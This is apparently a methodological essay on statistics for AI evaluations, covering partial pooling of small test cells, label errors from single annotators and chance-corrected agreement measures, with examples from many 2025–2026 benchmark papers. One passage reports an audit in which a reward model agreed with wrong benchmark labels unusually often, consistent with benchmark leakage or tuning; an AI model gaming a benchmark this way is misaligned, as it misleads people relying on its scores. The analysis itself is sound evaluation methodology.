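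*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices were given five laboratory tasks, and about half of the novices could use language models as well as the internet. That group had a higher success rate in four tasks, but no single difference was significant. A hierarchical model fitted after the trial estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. When Hong and colleagues tried other statistical models, the pooled estimate hardly changed, but the estimates for individual tasks did. Evaluators should expect the same with small cells, because the estimate for a single cell depends much more on the pooling assumptions than the average does.

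### When one cell really is different

Safety evaluators often cross factors to find the one combination in which a system fails, and partial pooling can hide that combination. Suppose the model had got 6 of 15 right in the weakest cell, 12 in the strongest and 11 in each of the other six, which again makes 84. The observed variance is now 0.0152, barely above the 0.014 expected from sampling, so $w$ is only 0.08. The cell that scored 40% gets an estimate of 68%, and a reader who saw only the pooled estimates would miss the failure.

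The estimate of 68% could be right, since even if the true accuracy were 70% everywhere, at least one of the eight cells would score 6 or lower in about 12% of evaluations. Whether we should believe it depends on how plausible it was beforehand that the AI system would fail in one condition. Assuming normally distributed deviations makes an isolated failure among otherwise similar cells very improbable.

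Fogliato and colleagues raise a related objection to their own method. The method minimises the average squared error over all subgroups, which is the wrong goal for someone who cares about only some of them. Their intervals also have the intended coverage only on average across subgroups, so an evaluator can't rely on them to test a particular one. The risk of missing a failure grows if evaluators also use the pooled interval to decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes skipping a task's remaining items once the interval for the model's overall performance on it is narrow enough, but those items might have exposed the failure.

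Medical statisticians have the same problem in basket trials, which test one cancer drug on several small groups of patients, each with a different type of tumour. Pooling can make the drug look effective in a group where it does nothing, because it worked in the others. *Frequentist analysis of basket trials with one-sample Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (2023) notes that this kind of shrinkage can raise the false positive rate. One remedy, the exchangeability-nonexchangeability model (EXNEX), allows each group either to share the common distribution or to have its own. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) prefers it because it limits the damage from groups unlike the rest.

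A simplified version for the corpus assumes that the suspicious cell either has the same accuracy as the other seven or has its own, anywhere from 0% to 100%. The result depends on how probable the evaluator considered a separate accuracy before seeing the data.

| Assumption about the cell with 6 of 15 correct | Estimate |
|---|---|
| It has nothing in common with the other cells | 40% |
| It has its own accuracy with a prior probability of 50% | 44% |
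| Length, domain and stakes predict its accuracy | 55% |
| It has its own accuracy with a prior probability of 10% | 56% |
| It varies around the overall average like any other cell | 68% |

The estimate is 55% because the model includes the factor effects. Short transcripts, finance and low stakes each lower the score, so the model predicts low accuracy for the cell that combines all three. Including the effects helps even more in the original corpus, where the three effects add up exactly. On the percentage scale, the prediction for the weakest cell therefore equals the observed 53%, and its standard error falls from about 12 points to 8. However, narrow priors on the factor effects move the prediction back towards 70%. Including the factors also can't fully reveal a failure that occurs only in one combination, so the estimate in the altered example is 55% rather than 40%.

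Evaluators who pool should therefore print the raw count beside each pooled estimate. A reader who sees "6 of 15" next to "68%" can tell that pooling has changed the score a lot, and can work out the cell's own interval of 20% to 64%. Evaluators should also repeat the analysis with different priors. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds this variation into its method by combining partial pooling with imprecise probability, which uses a set of probability distributions instead of one.

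If the conclusion about a cell depends on the prior, more items from that condition will help more than a better prior. If the score stayed at 40% on 60 new items, the interval from that cell alone would be 29% to 53%, far below the 74% that the model averaged in the other seven cells.

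## What labels from a single annotator do to a score

Every calculation so far assumes the reference labels are correct. The model's 84 "correct" answers in the invented corpus are the ones that match one annotator's labels. If some of those labels are wrong, the model's true accuracy may be higher or lower than 70%, depending on whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the annotator.

### Random label errors

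The simplest error model assumes that the annotator's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy and $e$ the label error rate, the share of items with a wrong label. With two possible answers, the model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected score is

$$q=a(1-e)+(1-a)e, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

| Label error rate | True accuracy behind a score of 70% | Score of a perfect model | Items per cell for 80% power at 70% true accuracy |
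|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 100% | 47 |
| 5% | 72% | 95% | 58 |
| 10% | 75% | 90% | 74 |
| 20% | 83% | 80% | 134 |

At an error rate of 30%, a perfect model would score 70%.

Random errors pull scores towards 50% and shrink every difference between conditions by the factor $1-2e$. A model with a true accuracy of 50% still scores 50% on average, so these errors don't make guessing look like skill. Real effects are more likely to be missed, however, and the last column shows how many extra items compensate for this.

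Error rates of 5% or 10% are realistic. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the complexity of computer code, cites a 2021 estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets. The estimate is 6% for the image collection ImageNet and 10% for the drawing collection QuickDraw. Deception is probably harder to label than photographs are.

If the researchers knew that exactly 10% of labels were wrong at random, they could correct both ends of the overall interval with the formula above. The Wilson interval of 61.3% to 77.5% would become 64% to 84%, which is higher and wider. In practice they also have to estimate the error rate. If a reliable expert checked 30 randomly chosen items and found three wrong labels, the Wilson interval for the error rate would be 3% to 26%. The corrected accuracy could then be anywhere from 71% to 91%, and this range doesn't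 yet include the uncertainty from sampling the test items.

### Mistakes that the model shares

For deception, it is hard to defend the assumption that the annotator's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. An annotator may take hedging or apologetic language as a sign of deceit, and a language model trained on human writing may have learned the same association. On a pair where that cue is misleading, both choose the wrong transcript, and the model's answer is scored as correct.

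Let $s$ be the share of wrong labels that the model agrees with. Correcting the labels would remove the credit for those items and add credit for the rest, so

$$a=q+e(1-2s).$$

The score is accurate if the model agrees with half of the wrong labels, and inflated if it agrees with more than half. If 12 of these 120 labels are wrong and we don't know which, the true number of correct answers could be anywhere from 72 (60%), if the model agreed with all 12, to 96 (80%), if it agreed with none.

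Adding the uncertainty from sampling the items widens this range to 51%–86%. The claim that the model beats chance overall still holds, but only just, and 14 shared errors would overturn it. Fewer errors can overturn a claim about a single cell. In the cell with 12 of 15 correct, one shared error leaves 11 correct, and the Wilson interval becomes 48% to 89%, which includes chance.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) may have found a real case. It used statistical models of many systems' answers to each item to detect probable label errors in benchmarks for reward models, which score the responses of other models during training. One leading reward model agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. According to the audit, this is consistent with benchmark data having leaked into training, or with tuning to the benchmark. If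 10% of labels were wrong, two models with these agreement rates and the same score would differ in true accuracy by 8 points. The comparison may overstate the gap in agreement, because the method looks for items with unexpected answers and so tends to select those where most models disagree with the label.

The same bounds apply when the labels themselves are the result. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, had a single AI assistant label 67 shopping conversations and reported that the chatbots had offered options or referrals in 52 of them (77.6%). Counting one borderline case would raise this to 79.1%. If seven labels were wrong and we didn't know which, the true share could be anywhere from 67% to 88%. Tannenbaum left out confidence intervals partly because they would not correct labeling errors. That is true, but bounds like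 these would have shown how much such errors could change the share.

### False effects

Label errors can also create a difference between conditions that doesn't exist. The model scored 76.7% on long transcripts and 63.3% on short ones. Suppose its true accuracy is 76.7% on both, the labels for long transcripts are all correct, and 15 of the 60 short items have wrong labels because a short transcript gives the annotator less evidence. If those errors are random, the expected score on the short items is

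$$0.767\times0.75+0.233\times0.25=0.633.$$

This reproduces the whole main effect of length, although length makes no difference to the model. An error rate of 25% is high, but fewer wrong labels can produce a false effect if the model makes the same errors as the annotator. If both wrongly picked the more alarming transcript in eight high-stakes pairs, correcting those labels would reduce the high-stakes score from 46 to 38 and remove the effect of stakes.

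Uneven errors have changed benchmark results. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, with errors unevenly split between the "yes" and "no" answers. With the corrected labels, some of the best models on POPE's main metric fell to the bottom. In the 2021 work that *BigO(Bench)* cites, correcting the full ImageNet test set and a smaller image set, CIFAR-10, did not change the order of models. The order changed only after the researchers artificially increased the share of items that were originally mislabelled.

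More items don't remove a systematic bias. Suppose the true accuracy is 65% and shared errors raise the expected score to 70%. With 120 items, a nominal 95% Wilson interval contains the true accuracy in about 81% of samples. With 1,200 items, that falls to about 4%, because the interval is narrower but still centered near 70%.

Simulating random errors doesn't reveal such a bias either. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several countries, randomly flipped labels in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreements. The model rankings stayed much the same, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. This is a useful check on noise, but we would expect stable rankings because random flips at a uniform rate pull all scores towards 50% and preserve their expected order. *XL-SafetyBench* cautions that the simulations don't rule out systematic bias.

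### Why checking only the failures is misleading

Evaluators often look for label errors among the items that a strong model got wrong, which is an efficient way to find them. If 12 of the 120 labels are wrong at random and the true accuracy is 75%, about nine of the errors are among the 36 answers scored as wrong, and only three are among the 84 scored as right.

But every correction found this way raises the score. Fixing the nine errors gives the model 93 correct answers, or 77.5%, which is above the true 75% because three wrong answers are still counted as correct. If the model shares the annotator's bias, the review misses more of the errors and the corrected score is even further too high.

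*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) illustrates the difference in image benchmarks built from items that earlier models had failed. When it corrected labels on one set of images in a way that could add or remove credit, a model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost it for 13% of its original successes. On the full sample of 598 images, a more lenient method accepted an additional answer alongside the original label, so it could only add credit. This raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points. The images differ, so the scoring method doesn't account for the whole difference between the two gains.

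### RadSaFE-200

A large evaluation can depend on one person's labels. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models under six conditions on RadSaFE-200, which has 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. A board-certified radiologist, who is a co-author of the paper, labelled all 865 answer options. The labels record whether choosing an option could cause meaningful harm (high-risk), whether the option directly supports an unsafe decision (unsafe), and whether it contradicts a short written explanation of the correct answer (contradiction). These labels don't affect accuracy, but they determine how dangerous each wrong answer is considered to be.

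A second radiologist, who was not board-certified and had six years of experience, labelled all the options again without seeing the first labels. The published percentages imply approximately these counts:

| Label | First reader | Second reader | Both readers | Agreement on all options | Share of the smaller set that the other reader also flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 289 | 597 | 269 | 59.8% | 93% |
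| Unsafe | 85 | 177 | 42 | 79.4% | 49% |
| Contradiction | 342 | 33 | 22 | 61.7% | 67% |

Agreement on "unsafe" looks best mainly because neither reader flagged about 645 of the options.

Wind and colleagues argue that the disagreements were systematic. They say the readers largely agreed about the clearest cases, but the less experienced reader had a lower threshold for labeling options high-risk or unsafe and a higher one for labeling contradictions. They add that the disagreement doesn't affect the main analyses, which use one consistent annotation.

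The last column can test the explanation about thresholds. If two readers rank the options in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line, the more lenient reader should also flag nearly all the options that the stricter one flags. This is the case for high-risk options. For unsafe options, however, the second reader flagged twice as many as the first but confirmed only half of the first reader's choices. For contradictions, the second reader flagged few options, and the first had not flagged a third of those. Different thresholds therefore explain the difference well for one of the three labels. With only one reader of each kind, it is impossible to tell whether experience caused the difference.

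Using the same labels in every condition protects some conclusions. The strongest result hardly depends on the labels, because few errors of any kind remained when models received the written explanation. Their average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and the high-risk error rate fell from 12.0% to 2.6%.

The claim in the paper's title is less secure. In one of its main examples, an agentic system that searches in several steps was more accurate than a simple system that retrieves reference material (78.1% against 76.0%), but it also made more high-risk errors (10.3% against 9.6%). If the second reader, like the first, rarely flagged correct answers as high-risk, that reader flagged about 90% of the wrong options. If the same share of the systems' errors were high-risk, the high-risk error rate would instead fall with the gain in accuracy, from about 22% for the simple system to about 20%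 for the agentic one. The actual share may differ, but because the labels are attached to the answer options, recalculating every safety figure with the second reader's labels would require no new model runs.

The absolute rates depend even more on the annotator. By the same rough calculation, the rate of high-risk errors without any added evidence would rise from 12% to about 24%, and the rate of contradictions would fall from 12.7% to about 1%. Wind and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute rates carry uncertainty that depends on the annotator.

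### CRADLE Bench

Another approach is to check agreement between annotators first and move to single labels once the guidelines seem settled. Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) did this in *CRADLE BENCH* with Reddit posts about mental health crises such as suicidal thoughts, domestic violence and child abuse. In each of the first three rounds, two mental health professionals independently labelled 60 posts, and the team discussed disagreements and revised the guidelines. From the fourth round, one professional labelled each post. The resulting benchmark has 600 test posts and 420 development posts.

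The checks improved the guidelines, but they provide limited evidence about the labels that followed. The annotators used the final set of 15 labels only in the third round, on 60 posts, and several labels came up only once or twice. Two more experts joined the original pair after that round. They completed training and qualification checks, but the three rounds of double labelling give no direct evidence of their agreement.

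Byun and colleagues measured agreement on each post with the Jaccard index, the number of labels both annotators gave divided by the number that at least one gave. It averaged 0.76 in the first round, 0.74 in the second and 0.76 in the third, so the third-round annotators chose different labels for at least 15 of the 60 posts. To the team's credit, the index held steady while the number of labels grew from six to 15. Two measures that correct for chance agreement moved in opposite directions, for reasons given in the next section.

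Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 both scored 0.86 on the same index against the test labels, so each agreed with the labels more closely than the two professionals agreed with each other. However, the models and the professionals were scored on different posts, and the third-round annotators had not yet resolved their disagreements. The two models' exact-match rates, 82.2% and 81.8%, differ by only two posts out of 600, which is too small a gap to interpret.

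A board-certified psychologist also reviewed 131 of the 600 test posts because their labels differed from the outputs of GPT and Claude models. Reviewing disagreements is a sensible use of an expert's time, but it is the one-sided check described above. Any correction towards the models' answers raises their scores, and the psychologist could not find mistakes that the annotator and both models shared. Also reviewing a random sample of the posts on which they agreed would have provided an estimate of how common those mistakes are.

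### One careful expert

A study can have good reasons to rely on one expert. Few people may be qualified to judge whether an AI system's transcript shows deception, and a less qualified second annotator may add more errors than they remove. A single person also tends to apply one rule throughout. If one annotator labels the finance items and another the medical ones, a difference in their thresholds will look like an effect of domain, so when several people share the work, each should label items from every cell. When comparing models on the same items, a strict or lenient rule often matters little as long as it is the same for every model.

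However, nobody can estimate the label error rate with only one label per item, and consistent mistakes do more damage than random ones because they don't average out. Even comparisons become unfair if one model has learned the annotator's habits better than another. Relying on a single expert is therefore easier to justify for a comparison than for an absolute rate, such as how often a model recognises deception.

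The expert can also relabel some items after a few weeks, in a new random order and without seeing the first labels or the model's answers. This measures how consistently the expert applies the rule. If 6 of 60 labels change, and slips are independent and equally likely on both occasions, the slip rate $r$ satisfies $2r(1-r)=0.1$, so $r$ is about 5%. Relabelling can also reveal a gradual change in the expert's standard, which would look like an effect of length if the expert first labelled all the short items and then all the long ones.

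Relabelling can't detect a mistaken rule. An annotator who always takes apologetic language as deceit will do so again, and the repeated mistake will count as agreement. The same happens when an annotator remembers a wrong first answer and repeats it. The slip rate is therefore best read as a rough minimum for the label error rate.

### A second label or a new item

Money left after the first round of labelling can pay for new items or for second labels on the existing ones. Suppose a second annotator relabels all 120 items, both annotators make errors independently at the same rate $e$, and an adjudicator resolves every disagreement correctly. A share $e^2$ of the labels then remains wrong, because both annotators got them wrong. For a true accuracy of 75%, the error formula gives the number of new single-label items that would improve precision as much as the second labels do.

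| Label error rate | Error rate after the second label | Equivalent number of new items |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 35 |
| 10% | 1% | 79 |
| 20% | 4% | 206 |

At an error rate of 10%, a second label is a better purchase than a new item if it costs less than about two thirds as much. The cost of the second label includes a share of the adjudication, and the cost of a new item includes its first label and model run. At an error rate of 5%, the second label has to cost less than about 30% as much as a new item, and at 20% it is worth buying even at the same price. The calculation assumes that the evaluator already knows the error rate and can correct for it, which favours new items. It also ignores the possibility that two annotators with similar training may make the same mistakes, which favours second labels.

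Research on training data supports a similar conclusion. Khetan (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, showed that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer several times if the annotators' quality exceeds a threshold. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled errors to a collection of handwritten digits and found that as the noise increased, relabelling became more valuable relative to adding new examples.

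Studies differ on whether it is better to rate more items or to collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each of $n$ documents ranked systems more stably than two ratings on each of $n/2$. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that up to 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible on a fixed budget, and *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also favours more responses per item. The disagreement may be partly due to what the ratings measure. The 2026 study used data on toxicity, where differences between people's reactions can be part of what an evaluator wants to know. If each pair of transcripts has one right answer, there is less to gain from collecting many opinions on it.

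These comparisons concern random variation between annotators. If the main worry is a bias that the annotator shares with the model, labelling new items with the same person does not help. The bias in the earlier example was five points, more than the standard error of 4.2 points from sampling 120 items. In the invented corpus, the first money should therefore go to independent second labels on a random sample from every cell. To make a claim about a particular cell, the researchers should have all 15 of its items relabelled, including those the model appeared to get right.

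## What agreement between annotators measures

Suppose the researchers hire a second annotator, who labels 50 randomly chosen items from the invented corpus without seeing the first annotator's labels. For each item in this double-labelled subset, each annotator decides which of the two transcripts is deceptive.

| | Second annotator: transcript 1 | Second annotator: transcript 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: transcript 1 | 21 | 4 |
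| First annotator: transcript 2 | 5 | 20 |

The annotators agree on 41 of the 50 items, a raw agreement of 82%. Two people choosing labels by coin toss would agree on about 25, so researchers usually report agreement with a coefficient that corrects for chance.

### Four corrections for chance

Many of these coefficients have the same form:

$$\frac{A_o-A_e}{1-A_e},$$

where $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Nobody observes $A_e$ directly. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, it follows from an assumption about how annotators would hand out labels if they had nothing in common, and each coefficient makes a different one.

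For two annotators and two labels, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of items to which each annotator gives the first label, and let $\bar p$ be their average.

- Cohen's kappa assumes that each annotator guesses at their own rate, so $A_e=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.
- Fleiss' kappa assumes that everyone guesses at the average rate, so $A_e=\bar p^2+(1-\bar p)^2$. Researchers mostly use it for three or more annotators, with $A_o$ as the share of pairs of annotators who agree, averaged over the items.
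- Krippendorff's alpha adds a small-sample correction to Fleiss' kappa. With $n$ items, it equals $\kappa_F+(1-\kappa_F)/2n$. More general versions allow for missing labels and for ordered categories, where a near miss counts as less of a disagreement.
- Gwet's AC1 uses $A_e=2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. This is largest when the two labels are equally common and shrinks when one of them dominates, whereas the chance terms of the two kappas grow.

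In the double-labelled subset, the first annotator chose transcript 1 in 50% of the items and the second in 52%. All four coefficients come to 0.64. They match because the random order of the transcripts keeps the two labels about equally common.

The simplest standard error for kappa treats $A_e$ as known:

$$\frac{1}{1-A_e}\sqrt{\frac{A_o(1-A_o)}{n}}=\frac{1}{0.5}\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times0.18}{50}}\approx0.11.$$

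This gives a 95% Wald interval for kappa of about 0.43 to 0.85, which has the weaknesses described earlier. The Wilson interval for 41 agreements out of 50 is 69% to 90%, which puts kappa between 0.38 and 0.80.

### From agreement to an error rate

Agreement is useful to an evaluator mainly as evidence about the label error rate. Suppose both annotators err at the same rate $e$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with balanced labels

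$$A_o=(1-e)^2+e^2, \qquad \kappa=(1-2e)^2, \qquad e=\frac{1-\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}.$$

A kappa of 0.64 therefore implies an error rate $e$ of 10%, with a Wilson interval of about 5% to 19%. Random label errors multiply the differences between conditions by $1-2e$, which is the square root of kappa, or 0.8.

The result depends on both assumptions. If the annotators' error rates differ, the data determine only the product $(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)=0.64$. The first annotator, whose labels the evaluation uses, could have made no errors while the second got 18% wrong, or the reverse. An expert can distinguish these cases by adjudicating the nine disagreements.

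Independence is harder to check. In each of the nine disagreements, exactly one annotator is wrong, so the two made at least nine errors between them, and their error rates average at least 9%. The formula adds one percentage point for items that both happen to get wrong. If both annotators also mistook an apology for deceit in five of the 41 pairs on which they agreed, their agreement would still be 82%, but their average error rate would be 19%.

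Errors can also coincide without a shared bias, because some items are harder than others. Suppose 64% of the items are obvious and both annotators guess on the rest. They agree on all of the obvious items and half of the others, which again makes 82%, but each mislabels 18% of the items. Agreement therefore sets a minimum for the annotators' average error rate but no useful maximum.

A subset of 50 is also too small to show where the errors are. If seven of the nine disagreements were among 25 short items and two among 25 long ones, the formula would give error rates of 17% and 4%. A gap that large could create a false effect of length, but the difference in disagreements would not be statistically significant (p = 0.14, Fisher's exact test).

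### When one label is much more common

Safety datasets are often unbalanced, which can make kappa much lower than the raw agreement rate. Suppose two annotators label 200 responses as safe or unsafe and agree on 170 of them, or 85%. Kappa is 0.70 if each annotator calls half of the responses unsafe, but only 0.17 if each calls 90% unsafe, because they would then agree on 82% by chance.

Researchers call this the kappa paradox, but the low value does reflect a weakness in the labels. In the unbalanced case, the annotators agree that most responses are unsafe, but each calls 20 responses safe, and they agree on only five of these.

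In the next table, two annotators each mislabel 10% of the safe responses and 10% of the unsafe ones, independently of each other. These error rates stay fixed while the share of responses that are truly unsafe varies.

| Truly unsafe | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 2% | 82% | 0.12 | 0.77 |

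When 10% of the responses are truly unsafe, half of those that an annotator calls unsafe are safe, compared with a tenth when half of the responses are unsafe. Kappa falls because the labels separate the two classes less well, while AC1 rises even though the annotators are no better. Chance-corrected measures can therefore move in opposite directions, as two did in CRADLE Bench, where some labels were rare.

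Statisticians disagree about which behaviour is preferable, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises the dispute. Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if annotators had assigned them all at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve on any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, which is an advantage with few items. It also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that AC1 rests on a different model and so isn't a corrected version of kappa. Kappa is more informative than AC1 for an evaluator who needs to know whether the labels can pick out the rare class. The full table of counts is better still, because readers can calculate any coefficient from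 it.

When one annotator gives every item the same label, chance agreement equals observed agreement, so Cohen's kappa is exactly zero. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for one attribute, although its raters agreed on 13 of 14 models. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, also found kappas of zero where one annotator always gave the same label, and it reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together.

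If both annotators give every item the same single label, the formula for kappa becomes 0/0 and kappa is undefined. Published tables report this case inconsistently. The geospatial study prints 0.00 for an attribute with 14 agreements out of 14, while a safety paper prints 1.000 in the same situation.

That paper, *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), presents a system in which language models debate whether a response breaks a safety policy. To test the system, three people labelled responses to nine kinds of prompt, most of them jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). The table shows three of the nine kinds, with 100 responses each. The last column is calculated from the published figures and assumes that all three people labelled every response.

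| Jailbreak | Unanimous | Fleiss' kappa | Published grade | Implied share of the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 0.53 | Moderate | 94% |
| AutoDAN | 83% | 0.77 | Substantial | 52% |
| Puzzler | 64% | 0.48 | Moderate | 65% |

DAN and Puzzler have similar kappas for different reasons. The annotators disagreed about 36 of the Puzzler responses but 8 of the DAN responses. DAN's kappa is low because of the imbalance, and it depends on so few disputed responses that changing one or two labels would change it noticeably. AutoDAN has a higher kappa than DAN even though the annotators disagreed twice as often about AutoDAN responses.

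Suleymanov and colleagues also give an average kappa of 0.786 over the nine sets. The paper lists a kappa of 1.000 for two of them, but its accuracy figures imply that every response in one set was safe and every response in the other was unsafe. Kappa is therefore undefined for both, and without them the average falls to 0.72.

### What "substantial" agreement means

The grades in that table come from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 and called arbitrary. It labels kappas of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

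Terms like "substantial agreement" don't reflect how the evaluator will use the labels. If two labels are equally common and two annotators make independent errors at the same rate, "substantial" corresponds to an error rate between about 5% and 11% for each annotator. At 11%, a perfect model would score only 89% against one annotator's labels. Those labels may be good enough for comparing two very different models, but not for deciding whether a model makes mistakes 5% of the time.

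The scale also ignores sampling error. The interval for the invented subset, 0.43 to 0.85, runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect". In a real example, from *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone. Two people independently classified the agents' actions as safe, unsafe or failing to do anything useful, without seeing which agent had produced them or what the reference labels were.

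| Actions | Number | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 158 | 86.1% | 0.78 | 0.69 to 0.87 |
| Borderline | 40 | 85.0% | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.91 |

We would expect annotators to agree less on borderline actions than on the others, but the estimates are almost the same. The interval for the 40 borderline actions is wide enough that agreement on them could be considerably lower.

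The grade can depend on the choice of coefficient too. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reports average raw agreement of 95%, with a kappa that is "moderate" on the scale and an AC1 (0.945) that is nearly perfect. The paper preferred AC1 and concluded that its labels were reliable. Since the grade depends on which coefficient is used, that conclusion needs other support, such as the number of rare-class items on which the annotators agreed.

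Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026) are more careful in *MISO-BR*. Three people labelled 816 social media comments in Brazilian Portuguese as misogynistic or not, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.788. Passos and colleagues caution that a grade of "substantial" isn't conclusive. They deliberately collected many misogynistic comments, which kept chance agreement down to 50%, so their kappa isn't comparable with one from an ordinary sample of comments.

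Kappas aren't comparable across different numbers of categories either. If annotators chose among 14 equally common categories and agreed 67% of the time, kappa would be about 0.65. That is almost the same as the kappa for the invented subset, where annotators agreed on 82% of items.

### Reviewing a label is not the same as assigning one

All these coefficients assume the annotators worked independently. In many projects, however, the second person sees a proposed label and accepts or rejects it. This takes less work, but a reviewer may accept a label they would not have chosen, either because it is also defensible or because seeing it influenced them.

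*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used both methods. It contains 1,000 records of AI agents at work, and each of the 497 unsafe records is labeled with one of 14 failure modes. Reviewers who saw the proposed labels changed 67 of the 497 failure-mode labels (13%), but only five of the 1,000 verdicts of safe or unsafe.

Three other people then labelled 50 unsafe records from scratch. Their labels for failure mode matched the existing ones only 67% of the time (101 of 150), even though the review had already corrected the mistakes it found. Agreement was higher for the source of the risk and the type of harm, at 85% each.

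The 67% that Li and colleagues present as inter-annotator agreement measures agreement with the reference labels. Agreement between the annotators could be higher or lower. One annotator matched the reference on 35 of the 50 records and another on 30, so the two could have agreed with each other on anywhere from 15 to 45. If annotators agreed with each other but not with the reference, that would be evidence against the reference labels.

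The best model matched the reference failure mode in only 16.5% of the unsafe records. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous labels explain part of the low score, but the gap between 16.5% and 67% is too large for ambiguity alone to explain.

Reviewers can also agree often because they accept nearly everything. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that diagnose faults in cloud software. One annotator drew a graph of how each of 500 faults had spread, and two reviewers independently accepted or rejected each graph. They agreed on 97.4% of their decisions, with a kappa of 0.59. Their acceptance rates imply that both rejected 10 graphs and that just one reviewer rejected each of another 13. So the reviewers disagreed on more than half of the 23 graphs that at least one of them rejected.

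For a different task, two members of the team independently coded 154 failed diagnoses and chose identical sets of codes for 144 (93.5%). This is weak evidence that outsiders would apply the coding scheme in the same way, because the two had developed it together from failed diagnoses.

The kappas in the phone study measure how consistently people classified the agents' actions. A kappa of 0.78 for those actions doesn't measure the reliability of the benchmark's own labels, which define the safe and unsafe action at each moment. The reviewer who checked those labels could see the initial label.

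### Disagreement as error and as judgement

When nobody has defined the right answer, annotators may disagree without any of them being wrong, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five language models label responses from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, in its category for drugs and weapons. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the responses. All five were older models, such as GPT-4o and small versions of Qwen, so current models may disagree less or more.

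If each response had one right label, the labels were balanced, and the models made errors independently and at the same rate, this would imply that each model mislabelled about 5% to 11% of the responses. But BeaverTails comes without detailed annotation guidelines, so two models may label a response differently even though both interpret "unsafe" reasonably.

Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguished two ways of setting up such a task. In the prescriptive approach, annotators apply a written policy, and a label that departs from the policy is an error. In the descriptive approach, annotators give their own judgement, and their disagreements are part of the result. The DICES dataset was built for the descriptive approach. The version that Oesterling and colleagues analysed has 350 conversations with a chatbot, each rated for safety by 123 people.

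In practice a dataset may contain both kinds of disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple set of rules to each DICES annotator's ratings and compared it with rules fitted to labels from safety experts. They distinguish three sources of disagreement, each with its own remedy:

- Some annotators misunderstood the task. They rated a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's response. Better training and quality control can reduce such errors.
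- Some instructions were ambiguous. When the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, the experts considered the response safe, but some annotators thought it should have objected. The remedy is to clarify the policy.
- Some groups of people seemed to have different standards. Annotators with a college education rated a suggestion of tea for a cough as unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while those with less education rated it safe. Here the developers have to decide whose judgement should count.

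The rules for each person or group come from only 350 conversations, so individual examples such as the tea are better treated as differences to investigate than as established ones. Oesterling and colleagues also note that the boundary between ambiguity and differing values is blurred, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

The two approaches require different reference labels. Under a written policy, each item has one correct label, so the label error rate is well defined, and a second annotator and an adjudicator can bring the reference labels closer to the correct ones. If many disagreements come from one unclear sentence in the policy, the evaluators should rewrite that sentence and relabel the items it affects.

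In the descriptive approach, the natural reference is the share of a specified population that would choose each label. Suppose 70% of people would call a response unsafe. Two people picked at random would agree only 58% of the time, without either making a mistake. A single annotator would give the minority's answer 30% of the time, and a majority vote of three would still do so 22% of the time. Evaluators therefore need many ratings per item, and they have to say whom the annotators represent. Scoring a model's "safe" label as wrong would leave out the fact that 30% of people would choose the same label.

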